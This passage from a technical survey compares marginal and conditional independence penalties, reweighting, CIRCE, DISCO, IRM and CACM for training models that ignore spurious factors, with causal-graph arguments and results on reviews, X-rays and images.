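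Makar and colleagues work out the benefit for linear models trained on data in which Y and Z are already independent. Let Δ be the average change in the input when Z changes. If the MMD is at most τ, the model's weight along the direction Δ can be at most τ/‖Δ‖. They then bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels and so how prone it is to overfitting. Without the penalty, the bound is

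A · √(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n,

and with the penalty it is

(A · B∥ + τ · B⊥/‖Δ‖) / √n.

A limits the size of the model's weights, B⊥ is how far inputs can extend along Δ, B∥ is how far they can extend in other directions, and n is the number of examples. Suppose Z is the background of a photograph, which takes up most of the picture, so that B⊥ is three times B∥. With τ = 0, the penalty divides the bound by √10, or about 3.2, as would having ten times as many examples. These are upper limits on overfitting, so the real gain may be smaller.

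The gain involves no loss of accuracy, because the best invariant predictor has an MMD of zero when Y and Z are independent. Makar and colleagues also prove that its MMD is no longer zero when Y and Z are correlated and the data are unweighted. Pushing the marginal MMD to zero then excludes the best invariant predictor, as in the example with X1.

The method needs every combination of Y and Z to occur in the data, since no weight can make up for a missing one. It also depends on causal direction. Makar and colleagues say that their results extend to problems that aren't anticausal if the association is purely spurious. This is right for selection but fails in the confounded causal-direction example. There, Y and Z agree in 70% of cases, so the weights are 0.71 for agreeing cases and 1.67 for disagreeing ones. Weighting changes the rate of X1 = 1 from 0.50 for both values of Z to 0.405 when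 Z = 1 and 0.595 when Z = 0. The weights create this dependence between X1 and Z because they depend on Y, which is a collider.

### Labels and spurious factors that vary continuously

All of this relies on sorting examples into groups. If Z is the angle of a lamp and Y is the angle of a face in a photograph, too few examples share a value to form groups. The marginal penalty is easy to adapt, because existing statistics can measure the dependence between two continuous quantities in a single batch. The conditional penalty is harder to adapt, because it requires measuring dependence at each value of Y.

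Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, turn the conditional problem into a marginal one. They start from a theorem of 1980, by which f(X) ⊥ Z | Y holds exactly when

E[ g(f(X)) · ( h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y] ) ] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The second factor is the part of h that Y cannot predict. For the photographs, we would work out which lamp angle to expect for each face angle, subtract it from the actual lamp angle, and require the model's output to be unrelated to what is left. Doing this for a rich set of functions, and not just for the angle itself, gives a penalty called CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance).

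The model doesn't appear in the subtracted term, so CIRCE needs only one regression, which the developer can run on held-out data before training. An older measure, HSCIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt Conditional Independence Criterion), needs three. Two of those involve the model's output, which changes during training, so the program has to repeat them for every minibatch, using only the examples in that batch.

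*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) presents a more recent alternative based on distance correlation, which compares the distances between examples in one variable with the distances between the same examples in another. The conditional version repeats the comparison around each value of Y, giving more weight to examples with labels close to that value. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 at every value of Y exactly when the conditional independence holds.

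Kavak and colleagues report that DISCO's time and memory requirements grow with the cube of the batch size, compared with the square for HSCIC and CIRCE. Doubling the batch therefore multiplies both by eight instead of four. But DISCO has only one setting to tune besides λ, while HSCIC and CIRCE each have three. With λ fixed, trying every combination of ten values per setting would take 10 training runs for DISCO and 1,000 for either of the others.

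The three penalties, DISCO, HSCIC and CIRCE, were compared by training models on biased images and testing them on unbiased ones, with five random seeds each. On face photographs, where the task was to predict the pose and the lamp angle was the spurious factor, the results did not differ significantly. The penalties also did about equally well at their best settings on simple drawn shapes, where the model had to predict a shape's vertical position and ignore its horizontal one. When the task was to predict the rotation of a simulated three-dimensional ellipsoid while ignoring its position, brightness and size, DISCO did slightly better than HSCIC, and CIRCE did poorly.

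Pogodin and colleagues reported that CIRCE outperformed earlier methods. Kavak and colleagues followed their set-up on the drawn shapes and saw the same trend for HSCIC but a different one for CIRCE. They could not explain the difference, except perhaps by their shorter training. This evidence shows no clear winner, so convenience is a reasonable basis for choosing. All three tasks are anticausal and all three penalties enforce the conditional independence, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a developer enforces the wrong independence.

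### Matched and mismatched penalties on text

The experiments that test this date from 2021 and 2022. They used BERT and the image networks of that period, so they are more useful for checking the theory than for predicting the behavior of much larger models.

Veitch and colleagues began with a case where they could produce exact counterfactuals. They took Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, kept the first twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and set Y to 1 for four or five stars. They chose Z by coin flip and encoded it in the text by adding a suffix to very common words. For example, "the" became "thexxxxx" for one value of Z and "theyyyyy" for the other. They then resampled the reviews so that Y and Z agreed only 30% of the time. A model could therefore be right 70% of the time by reading only the suffix and predicting the opposite.

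The problem is anticausal, like the film example, so the conditional penalty is the matched one. Swapping the suffixes gives the counterfactual version of each review. The swap changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of cases with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A strong enough marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities insensitive to the swap, but accuracy became very low.

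Two further experiments used the sentiment of real reviews as the spurious factor, with the star rating as a proxy for it. The causal-direction version had 58,393 training reviews, and the label was whether a review had received enough "helpful" votes. The anticausal version had 157,616, and the label was whether the product carried the category tag "Clothing" (boots usually don't). Y and Z again agreed 30% of the time in training. Veitch and colleagues tested the models by replacing positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa.

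The matched penalty reduced the models' sensitivity to this swap in both versions. In the anticausal version, the marginal penalty made the models more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

Veitch and colleagues call this effect strange and don't explain it, but the algebra of the marginal test may explain it. In the anticausal data, 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones are for products with the tag. Suppose an invariant model predicts the tag for 90% of the products that have it and 10% of those that don't. It then predicts the tag for 34% of positive reviews and 66% of negative ones, and the marginal penalty penalizes this gap. The model can close the gap by becoming less accurate or by raising its prediction whenever the text is positive. The second option reduces accuracy less at first, but it makes the predictions depend on sentiment, which is the dependence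 the developer wanted to remove.

The causal-direction data match the theory less exactly. To create the correlation, Veitch and colleagues set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so sentiment enters the definition of the label directly and there is no hidden common cause. This doesn't affect the marginal test, because the label is still a collider. They also dropped some reviews that had no votes. This is a mild form of selection, and the marginal test assumes no selection.

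The experiments then varied how often Y and Z agreed in the test data while keeping the training data fixed. The accuracy of the ordinary models fell sharply as agreement rose from the 30% seen in training. In the causal-direction version, the ordinary model did worse than chance when agreement reached 80%. The matched penalty gave the steadiest accuracy in both versions, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set, where the shortcut still works. In the helpfulness data, though, changing the agreement meant changing the vote thresholds, so a review could count as helpful in one test set and unhelpful in another.

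The last of these experiments used a correlation that already existed in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with a negation word such as "not" in the second sentence are much more likely to be contradictions. The problem is anticausal because the people who built the dataset received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it.

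Veitch and colleagues divided the pairs into groups by label and by whether a negation word was present, and measured accuracy in the worst group. A model that relies on negation words does badly on contradictions without them. The conditional penalty improved worst-group accuracy substantially and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training. The conditional penalty also failed when λ was too large, because the model then gave the same answer to every pair, which satisfies any independence condition but scores zero in the worst group.

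### Matched and mismatched penalties on images

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) ran the most direct comparison in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, changing only what the penalty conditions on. They used small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, with lighting as the spurious factor. The training data came from two separately assembled sets, called domains. The correlation between lighting and the toy's category was 0.9 in one domain, 0.95 in the other, and zero in the test data.

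In the causal graph, the toy's category label determines the lighting. One path from the toy's shape to the lighting is therefore a chain through the label, and conditioning on the label blocks it. The two domains also contained different toys, which opens a second path from shape to lighting through the domain, so the correct penalty has to condition on both the label and the domain.

| Penalty makes predictions independent of lighting... | Accuracy on test data |
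|---|---|
| given label and domain (correct) | 85.4% |
| given label only | 79.7% |
| given domain only | 76.2% |
| with no conditioning | 72.7% |
| no penalty at all | 65.5% |

The standard errors are about one percentage point or less, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance. Models trained with the wrong penalty did up to 13 points worse than those trained with the right one, but on these data they all still did better than models trained without a penalty.

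That may be partly because Kaur and colleagues chose λ using validation data from the same distribution as the test data. A developer with such data can find the value of λ at which a wrong penalty does the least harm. When they raised λ from 1 to 100, accuracy with the penalty that conditions only on the domain fell below 40%, while accuracy with the correct penalty hardly changed. Someone with only the biased training data could easily have chosen a bad λ. The 85.4% also depends on having labelled examples from the conditions in which the model will be used, which many developers don't have.

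Kaur and colleagues also report that the correct penalty reached 70.4% accuracy on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of the images in the two training domains but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Ordinary training reached 30.9%, and the best of the fourteen other methods they tried reached 50.0%. But those methods used only the information about which domain each image came from, while the penalty also used its colour, so the large gap reflects this extra information as well as the right independence. Dropping the domain from the correct penalty made little difference here (69.7%), as expected, because both domains draw on the same digits.

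Their results on Waterbirds are a fairer comparison. In this dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, and the model has to identify the type of bird regardless of the background. Kaur and colleagues used the background to define the domains, so all the methods in the table below had the same information except ordinary training, which does not use it. The bird type determines the background, so the conditional independence is the correct one to enforce.

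| Method | Independence | Worst-group accuracy (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 66.0% (3.7) |
| Standard MMD | Marginal | 68.1% (4.4) |
| Standard MMD | Conditional | 77.0% (1.2) |
| Adversarial | Marginal | 78.5% (1.8) |
| Adversarial | Conditional | 69.9% (3.3) |
| MMD as implemented by Kaur and colleagues | Conditional | 84.5% (0.6) |

The MMD rows fit the theory, but the adversarial rows contradict it. One possible explanation is the batch size of 16 images per background. If the two types of bird were equally common, a batch would contain on average fewer than one bird on the wrong background, leaving a conditional method almost nothing to compare. The two conditional MMD penalties enforce the same independence but differ by 7.5 points, so implementation can evidently matter about as much as choosing the right independence.

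None of these image datasets has a hidden common cause of Y and Z, which is the case where the marginal penalty should do better. To test this case, Kaur and colleagues used artificial data with two numerical features, one that determines the label and one that is spurious. In the first of three versions, the label influenced the spurious feature. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both, and in the third, inclusion in the data depended on both. The conditional penalty did better in the first and third versions and the marginal penalty did better in the second, in line with their theorem that no fixed independence is right for every kind of data.

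Makar and colleagues tested their reweighting on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell pneumonia from a clear scan and the spurious factor was the patient's sex. They removed most of the women without pneumonia from the training data, so that 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The scores below are the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance.

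| Training method | Sex unrelated to pneumonia in the test data | Same correlation as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Marginal penalty, no weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Conditional penalty, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Disease affects how the X-ray looks, so the problem is anticausal and the unweighted marginal penalty is mismatched. It still did about as well as the matched conditional penalty, with a difference well within the standard errors. Makar and colleagues suspect that the conditional penalty works less well because each group has few examples. The weighted marginal penalty avoids splitting the batch by label, and it scored best when the correlation disappeared.

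The results come from only five runs, and the ordinary model is an unreliable baseline. It scored just 0.71, with a standard error of 0.063, on test data with the same correlation as in training, where the shortcut should have helped it. Makar and colleagues did choose their settings without looking at data from the test distribution. They discarded every model whose weighted MMD on held-out training data differed significantly from zero, then picked the best performer among the rest.

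They also built their own version of the bird task, where the combination of weights and marginal penalty again performed best when the correlation changed. When they trained on data with no correlation between bird and background, the penalty still improved the results, as their analysis of overfitting predicts. However, they got this improvement with 200 land and 300 water backgrounds chosen to be easy to tell apart, and it disappeared when they used the full, messier collection.

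## Can the right penalty be chosen from the data alone?

The data alone cannot determine the right penalty if the developer has recorded only the input X, the label Y and the spurious factor Z. An anticausal process and a causal-direction process with confounding can produce exactly the same data, yet they require different penalties. Data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, can sometimes distinguish the two processes, but only under assumptions about what changes between environments.

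### One table, two causal stories

The rules of probability let us write any joint distribution of the three variables as

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y, Z) · P(X | Y, Z).

This describes an anticausal process in which a hidden cause picks values for Y and Z together, and Y and Z then shape the input. We can also write the same distribution as

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) · P(X | Z) · P(Y | X, Z).

This describes a causal-direction process with confounding, in which a hidden cause U determines Z, Z shapes the input, and the label depends on the input and U. If Z is an exact copy of U, replacing Z with U in the last factor leaves every probability unchanged. Every dataset therefore fits both graphs. By the theorem of Veitch and colleagues, the anticausal graph requires the conditional penalty, while the confounded graph requires the marginal penalty.

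A proof in *ZIN* (2022), a paper on learning invariant predictors without environment labels, uses a similar construction. The proof feeds a spurious feature and a random number into the inverse of the label's conditional distribution. The resulting artificial label has the same relationship to the spurious feature as the real label does, so the spurious feature can take the role of cause.

These general recipes may leave an invariant predictor with no useful information, but in the following example it has some under both stories. Each of 4,000 reviews has two features, A and B, which are 0 or 1. Within each row of the table, A and B are unrelated.

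| Label and spurious factor | Reviews | Reviews with A = 1 | Reviews with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1, Z = 1 | 1,400 | 1,050 (75%) | 900 (64%) |
| Y = 1, Z = 0 | 600 | 450 (75%) | 500 (83%) |
| Y = 0, Z = 1 | 600 | 150 (25%) | 100 (17%) |
| Y = 0, Z = 0 | 1,400 | 350 (25%) | 500 (36%) |

In the anticausal story, Y and Z have a hidden common cause. Y causes A, which differs from Y in a quarter of cases, and Y and Z together influence B. Changing Z would change B in some reviews but never A, so the invariant predictors are those that use only A. The best of them is right 75% of the time.

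In the causal-direction story, B is a coin flip independent of Z. B and Z each raise the chance that A = 1 by 0.2, and the label depends on A, B and a hidden cause that always equals Z. Changing Z would now change A in some reviews but never B. The invariant predictors use only B, and the best of them is right 70% of the time.

Both stories produce every number in the table. Feature A passes the conditional test and fails the marginal one (its rate is 0.60 when Z = 1 and 0.40 when Z = 0), while B does the opposite. If a developer trains one model with each penalty, each model will pass the test for its own penalty. A is more accurate on held-back data whichever story is true. But if the causal-direction story is true, a model that copies A will change its answer in at least 20% of reviews when Z changes.

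An experiment could distinguish the two stories. If someone assigned Z by coin flip, the rate of A = 1 would be 0.50 for both values of Z in the anticausal story, but still 0.60 and 0.40 in the causal-direction story. Without an experiment or other extra information, a method can infer the direction from X, Y and Z only by making an assumption that rules out one of the stories, for example by limiting the kinds of function that can turn causes into effects.

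### What the developer has to supply

Kaur and colleagues worked out how much of the causal graph a developer needs to know. In their graphs, the intended features and one or more spurious attributes together produce the input, and in the main version the intended features also cause the label. They looked for a predictor with the same risk (expected loss) on every dataset in a family. These datasets differ in how the attributes relate to the label, but not in the probability of each label given the intended features.

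By their Theorem 2.1, a predictor that violates any of the independences the graph implies for the intended features will have a higher risk in some dataset of the family than in others. Every function of the intended features satisfies these independences, so a predictor that violates one must be using the attribute, which is the only other part of the input. One can then construct two datasets that differ only in how the attribute relates to the label, and the predictor's risk will differ between them.

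Proposition 3.1 lists the independences, which depend on why the attribute and the label are associated. The association can come from confounding, from selection, or from the label influencing the attribute, as in the toy photographs. Kaur and colleagues call the last case a "causal shift", but "label-driven" is clearer because their name is easily confused with the question of whether the input causes the label. The table below also includes their results for anticausal problems.

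| Relation between Z and the label | Correct independence if the intended features cause the label | Correct independence if the label causes the intended features |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (no association) | Marginal and given Y | Marginal and given Y |
| Label-driven (Y influences Z) | Given Y | Given Y |
| Confounded | Marginal | Given Y |
| Selected | Given Y | Given Y |

As with the toy photographs, conditioning on the label is correct when the label causes the attribute, even if the intended features cause the label. The marginal penalty is the only correct choice only when the intended features cause the label and a hidden common cause links the label to Z. A developer who trusts these graphs therefore needs to determine only whether that case applies.

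The entry for selection in the causal direction is conditional, because the theorem requires the frequency of each label among cases with the same intended features to stay fixed. Choosing cases by their labels usually changes this frequency. Kaur and colleagues note that it stays fixed if the intended features determine the label completely, or if the remaining noise in the label is unrelated to whatever drives the selection.

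Theorem 3.1 follows from comparing the rows. The marginal independence fails for label-driven and selected attributes, and the conditional one fails for confounded attributes in the causal direction, so no single independence is valid everywhere. Kaur and colleagues conclude that a method with a fixed constraint will, on some dataset, produce a predictor whose risk is not invariant. As worded, this is too strong, because the wrong penalty in the earlier confounded example left only constant predictors, whose risk stays the same as long as the labels keep their proportions. It is safer to say, as they do in their introduction, that such a method can't produce an optimal classifier on every dataset.

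Their algorithm, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), has two phases. In the first, the developer states the relation between the label and each attribute, and the program looks up the matching independence condition. If the data don't fit the standard graph, the developer supplies a complete graph instead. The program then checks, for each attribute, whether every path to the intended features is already blocked. If not, it looks for other recorded variables, possibly including the label, that together would block every path.

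In the second phase, CACM adds an MMD penalty for each attribute to the training loss. The penalty compares predictions across the attribute's values, within each combination of label and environment if the attribute is label-driven, and within each environment if it is confounded. Different attributes of the same images can therefore get different penalties. When Kaur and colleagues swapped the roles of two attributes of the toy photographs, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%.

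CACM is thus "adaptive" in that it derives the penalty from what the developer already believes. Kaur and colleagues argue that such beliefs are often easy to obtain, and they classify the attributes of several public datasets. They call the background of the bird photographs and the negation words in MNLI label-driven, and they treat the demographic group mentioned in an online comment as confounded with toxicity.

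Some of these classifications are debatable. In a set of satellite images labelled by land use, they call the region confounded because some combinations of region and land use are easier to collect and so are over-represented. That sounds like selection, but they reject this reading because nobody chose the images by their labels. If land use is a causal-direction problem, the right penalty depends on this fine distinction between confounding and selection.

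### What several environments add

Let E be the environment that an example came from. In the simplest graph of Kaur and colleagues, the environment affects the spurious attributes but not the intended features. If every attribute is on record, and all the attributes associated with the label have the same relation to it, the following tests identify that relation:

1. If Y and Z are independent, the relation is "independent".
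2. If they are associated, but Y is independent of E given Z, the attribute is selected.
3. If Y depends on E given Z, but X is independent of E given Y and Z, the attribute is label-driven.
4. If X also depends on E given Y and Z, the attribute is confounded.

The test for selection works because, in selected data, the environment is associated with the label only through Z. In label-driven and confounded data, the environment influences Z, and so does either the label or its hidden cause. Z is therefore a collider, and holding it fixed creates an association between the environment and the label.

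The test for a label-driven attribute also holds Y fixed. If Y drives Z, this blocks the path from E to the intended features. If a hidden cause influences both Y and Z, Y is a collider between the hidden cause and the intended features, and holding it fixed opens the path.

Kaur and colleagues give these tests for problems in which the intended features cause the label, but the tests also lead to the right penalty when the label causes the features. In that case Y is no longer a collider, so confounded data pass the test for a label-driven attribute. That classification is wrong, but it leads to the conditional penalty, which is correct for anticausal data. An environment that changes only Z is a weak version of the coin-flip experiment, so it can distinguish causal explanations that a single dataset cannot.

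The tests fail when the intended features also vary with the environment. The label then depends on E through those features, even among cases with the same Z, so selected data fail the selection test. The input also varies with E when Y and Z are both fixed, so label-driven data fail the test meant to identify them. As a result, the tests classify every attribute associated with the label as confounded. This would happen with the toy photographs, because their two training domains contain different toys. The tests would lead to the penalty that conditions only on the domain, which gave lower accuracy than the correct one. Kaur and colleagues accept that in this more general graph a person has to supply the relation.

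### Methods that use only the environment

Many methods never look at Z and apply their constraint to the environment instead. Kaur and colleagues sort them by the independence they enforce.

| Constraint | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| f(X) ⊥ E | The same distribution of predictions in every environment | DANN, standard MMD |
| f(X) ⊥ E, given Y | The same distribution among cases with the same label | Conditional DANN, conditional MMD |
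| Y ⊥ E, given f(X) | The same chance of each label among cases with the same prediction | IRM |

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) applies the adversarial training described earlier to the environment, and its conditional version applies it within each label. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is an algorithm, distinct from the invariant risk minimiser. It learns features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment.

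Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, use the standard practical version of IRM, which minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w · f)‖² ], evaluated at w = 1.

R_e(f) is the loss in environment e, and w multiplies the model's raw scores. The penalty is positive whenever making the model slightly more or less confident would reduce the loss in some environment. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. A model that relies on it with the same confidence in both will be underconfident in the first or overconfident in the second, and the penalty discourages both errors.

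IRM's independence holds for the intended features if they cause the label and the environment affects the label only through them. It then still holds when the intended features change, whereas both DANN and its conditional version fail. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) contrasts this with a graph in which the environment also affects the label directly. For example, if two hospitals diagnosed pneumonia by different standards, the same signs on an X-ray would lead to different labels, and IRM's constraint would be wrong.

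Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on two tasks they class as causal (the helpfulness of book reviews and the topic of news articles) and one they class as anticausal (whether a plot description belongs to a thriller or a romance). They tested each task with three kinds of planted shortcut (label-driven, confounded and selected), which gave nine combinations. The shortcut's correlation with the label was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and was reversed in the test data. On that test data, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training set, it did worse, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

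The same formula worked in both causal directions, so the developer doesn't need causal knowledge to choose the penalty, but still needs it to choose the environments. Grunenwald and colleagues designed their environments so that the shortcut varied while the real relationship stayed fixed. They also kept the classes balanced, which the anticausal task requires. If thrillers were more common in one environment, the same plot description would be more likely to belong to a thriller there, and even the intended features would violate the constraint. Grunenwald and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers found little benefit from IRM when they used MNLI's natural genres as environments, and more when they designed the environments to differ in a known bias.

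For linear models, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, state exactly how much the environments must differ. For any set of variables that includes a misleading one, the best regression on that set must have different coefficients in at least two environments. A variable is misleading if it helps predict the part of the label that the true causes leave unexplained. In their example of a classifier for cows and camels, if 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another, the change in how well the background predicts the label shows that the background is misleading.

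Even when this condition holds, finding the answer can be impractical. Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments, even if we know all the variances and covariances exactly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of variables. Gu and colleagues offer a faster method that works under additional assumptions about how the variables are related.

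Small differences between environments are another practical problem. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) describes a regression method with a setting that moves the estimate from ordinary least squares towards the causal coefficients, including in a model with a hidden common cause. Increasing this setting can reduce the bias but may also make the estimate noisier, particularly when the environments differ only slightly.

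Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, say that their method, ACIA, removes the dependence on explicit causal structures. On tissue images from several hospitals, they report 84.4% accuracy, against 65.5% for the best competing method. However, their problem statement already assumes that the label and the environment both cause the input, and one of their penalties makes the learned features independent of the environment given the label. Developers don't have to draw a detailed graph but still have to know that the problem is anticausal, which they can't learn from X, Y and Z.

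### When the intended features and Z share a cause

All the independences in the table of four relations depend on the assumption that only the label links the intended features to Z. This assumption can easily fail, as in the books example, where the type of product influences both the features and Z.

Suppose half the reviews are of books. Let A be an intended feature that is 1 in 80% of book reviews and 20% of other reviews, and let the sentiment Z be positive in the same proportions. Within each type of product, A and Z are unrelated. The label equals A 90% of the time and depends on nothing else. Changing Z never changes A, so a predictor that copies A is invariant and 90% accurate.

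This predictor fails both standard tests. A is 1 in 68% of positive reviews and 32% of negative ones. Among reviews with Y = 1, the figures are 95% and 81%. Either penalty will therefore push the model to discard part of a good signal. If the developer has recorded the type of product, they can apply the penalty within each type. Kaur and colleagues similarly prove that when the intended features vary with the environment E, only the independences that condition on E remain valid. They recommend conditioning on E whenever there is doubt. Conditioning on the shared cause isn't possible if nobody recorded it.

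*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) reviews earlier explanations of why removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy. One is that removing everything correlated with the spurious feature from a representation also removes parts of the core features, as in the books example. Another is that the core features alone are too noisy to predict the label well. The paper adds a linear example in which the target depends on two core features and the spurious feature is a combination of both. The training data contain no information about one core feature, and removing the spurious feature increases the error.

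### Data from mixed sources

A dataset may also contain both causal directions, as the Yelp reviews seem to. Suppose we pool the 2,000 anticausal reviews and the 2,000 confounded causal-direction reviews from the earlier examples. X1 is the intended feature in both halves and passes the appropriate test in each. In the pooled data, its rate is 0.60 when Z = 1 and 0.40 when Z = 0, so it fails the marginal test. Among reviews with Y = 1, the rates are 0.70 and 0.81, so it also fails the conditional test. The developer has to know which half each review belongs to and apply a different penalty to each half.

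*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Feder, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in recommendation systems. A viewer sees a film's description and a score such as "92% match" and decides whether to watch. Feder and colleagues argue that the viewer's beliefs about cause and effect generate the data. A "causal" user believes that the description and score give the film its value, while an "anticausal" user believes that the film's value produced them. The spurious factor is the environment, such as the year, since fashions change. If the environment and the choice are confounded, predictions for causal users have to satisfy the marginal independence, and predictions for anticausal users have to satisfy the conditional one.

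Separate experiments tested the two cases. With simulated causal users choosing beers, the marginal penalty kept accuracy stable when fashions changed sharply, but the conditional penalty and ordinary training did not. With simulated anticausal users choosing clothes, only the conditional penalty was robust. The product data were real, but the choices were simulated from the assumed causal graphs, so the experiments confirm the theory but don't show that real customers divide into these types.

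Feder and colleagues also prove that knowing the causal direction may not be enough. Two groups of users can have the same direction and produce identical pooled training data, yet need different invariant predictors. For one group, the environment affects the film's features and the features affect the score, so an invariant predictor can't use the score. For the other, the score affects the features and the environment doesn't affect the score, so the predictor can use it. In an artificial dataset with anticausal users of both kinds, accuracy in a new environment was as follows.

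| Training | Users whose score depends on the environment | Users whose score doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.0% | 75.1% |
| Conditional penalty, one model for everyone | 64.6% | 78.1% |
| Conditional penalty, separate models | 75.6% | 85.2% |

Feder and colleagues suggest sorting users by experiment, by tests of conditional independence or by prior knowledge. The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. When they moved a quarter of each group into the other, separate models were still more accurate in the new environment than an ordinary model trained on everyone.

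## Does satisfying the right penalty make a predictor invariant?

A predictor can satisfy the right independence exactly and still change its answer every time the spurious factor Z changes. Veitch and colleagues note that the independence in their theorem is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Later work shows how far from invariant a predictor that satisfies the independence can be, and what a developer would have to assume for it to be sufficient.

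### How changes can cancel

One reason for the gap is that independence concerns the distribution of predictions, while invariance concerns the prediction for each review. In the confounded causal-direction example, X1 is a fair coin, X2 is a copy of Z, and the marginal test is the right one. The rule "output 1 if X1 differs from X2" outputs 1 for the half of reviews with X1 = 0 when Z = 1, and for the half with X1 = 1 when Z = 0. The rate is 0.50 in both cases, so the rule passes the marginal test exactly. But changing Z changes X2 and not X1, so the prediction flips in every review.

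An experiment that compared only totals would miss this too. If someone set Z by coin flip, the rule would still output 1 half the time for each value. Veitch and colleagues write this weaker property as

P(f(X) | do(Z = z)) = P(f(X) | do(Z = z′)),

where "do" means setting Z from outside. They point out that it is already enough to imply the independence in their theorem.

The penalty is zero both for this rule and for copying X1, so which one is learned depends on the rest of the training loss. In this example, that loss favors X1. Copying X1 is right 70% of the time, while the rule is right only 50% of the time, because the label is 1 in half of the reviews where X1 and X2 differ and in half of those where they match. Every predictor that passes the marginal test here, including one that outputs probabilities, depends either on X1 alone or only on whether X1 and X2 match, so the one with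 the lowest cross-entropy is a function of X1.

Minimizing the loss can also select a bad predictor. Suppose the hidden cause is product type, all book reviews are positive, all gadget reviews are negative, and X1 records whether a review contains technical detail. Detail makes gadget reviews much more helpful and book reviews slightly less helpful. Each cell of the table contains a quarter of the reviews.

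| Share of reviews that shoppers find helpful | Gadgets (Z = 0) | Books (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No technical detail (X1 = 0) | 10% | 80% |
| Technical detail (X1 = 1) | 90% | 60% |

Copying X1 is now right 65% of the time, while the rule "output 1 if X1 differs from X2" is right 75% of the time and has lower cross-entropy (0.54 against 0.63). In effect, the rule infers the product from the sentiment and scores the detail for that product. The developer has the right graph and penalty, and the penalty is exactly zero, but training selects a predictor whose output flips whenever the sentiment changes.

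The conditional penalty has the same weakness. Suppose every film review either praises or criticizes the acting, and does the same for the plot. Each opinion matches the rating 75% of the time, and the two are independent given the rating. A predictor that uses the opinion of the acting for horror films and the opinion of the plot for romances is equally reliable in both genres, so it satisfies the penalty. But changing the genre would change its prediction whenever the two opinions disagree, which they do in 37.5% of reviews. A predictor that uses both opinions for every film is no more accurate, though it has a lower cross-entropy (0.46 against 0.56).

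Veitch and colleagues' other reason is that Z can affect a prediction even when Z and the prediction are independent in the data. This can happen if some values of Z are missing from the training data. For example, a predictor trained only on horror films and romances may treat those genres alike but still treat documentaries differently. It can also happen if the causal graph omits a common cause of Z and X.

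For example, suppose that warm feelings make people write longer reviews, but that easygoing people write warmer and shorter ones. Let V be how easygoing a reviewer is and N be everything else that affects sentiment, both independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Let

sentiment Z = V + N and length L = Z − 2V.

Substituting gives L = N − V, which is independent of N + V. Length and sentiment are therefore independent in the data, even though raising the sentiment by one unit would make every review one unit longer. A coin-flip experiment would reveal this effect, because the effect doesn't average out across reviews. Veitch and colleagues call such behaviour unusual, and this example works only if the coefficient of V is exactly 2.

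### Three definitions of invariance

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, by Fawkes and Evans, distinguishes three definitions that are easy to confuse. Let R be any variable, such as a prediction, and let R(z) be the value R would have had if Z had been set to z.

| Definition | Requirement, for all z and z′ |
|---|---|
| Almost-sure invariance of R | R(z) = R(z′) almost surely |
| Distributional invariance of R given W | P(R(z) = r given W = w, Z = z) = P(R(z′) = r given W = w, Z = z) |
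| Functional invariance of f | f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost surely |

Functional invariance is the definition that Veitch and colleagues use. It applies almost-sure invariance to the output of a function.

The distributional definition compares predictions among reviews with the same value of W. If W is empty, we take all the horror reviews together and ask whether their predictions would have had the same distribution had the films been romances. The rule "X1 differs from X2" passes this test. If W is X1, we ask the same question separately for each value of X1, and the rule fails, because among reviews with X1 = 1 it always outputs 0 for one value of Z and 1 for the other.

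Almost-sure invariance implies distributional invariance given any W. The converse is guaranteed only if W includes R. In that case, we compare only reviews that actually received the same prediction, say 1. Since they all received a 1, the distribution of their predictions stays the same only if each review would still have received a 1. Functional invariance is therefore equivalent to distributional invariance given the whole input X, because X determines f(X).

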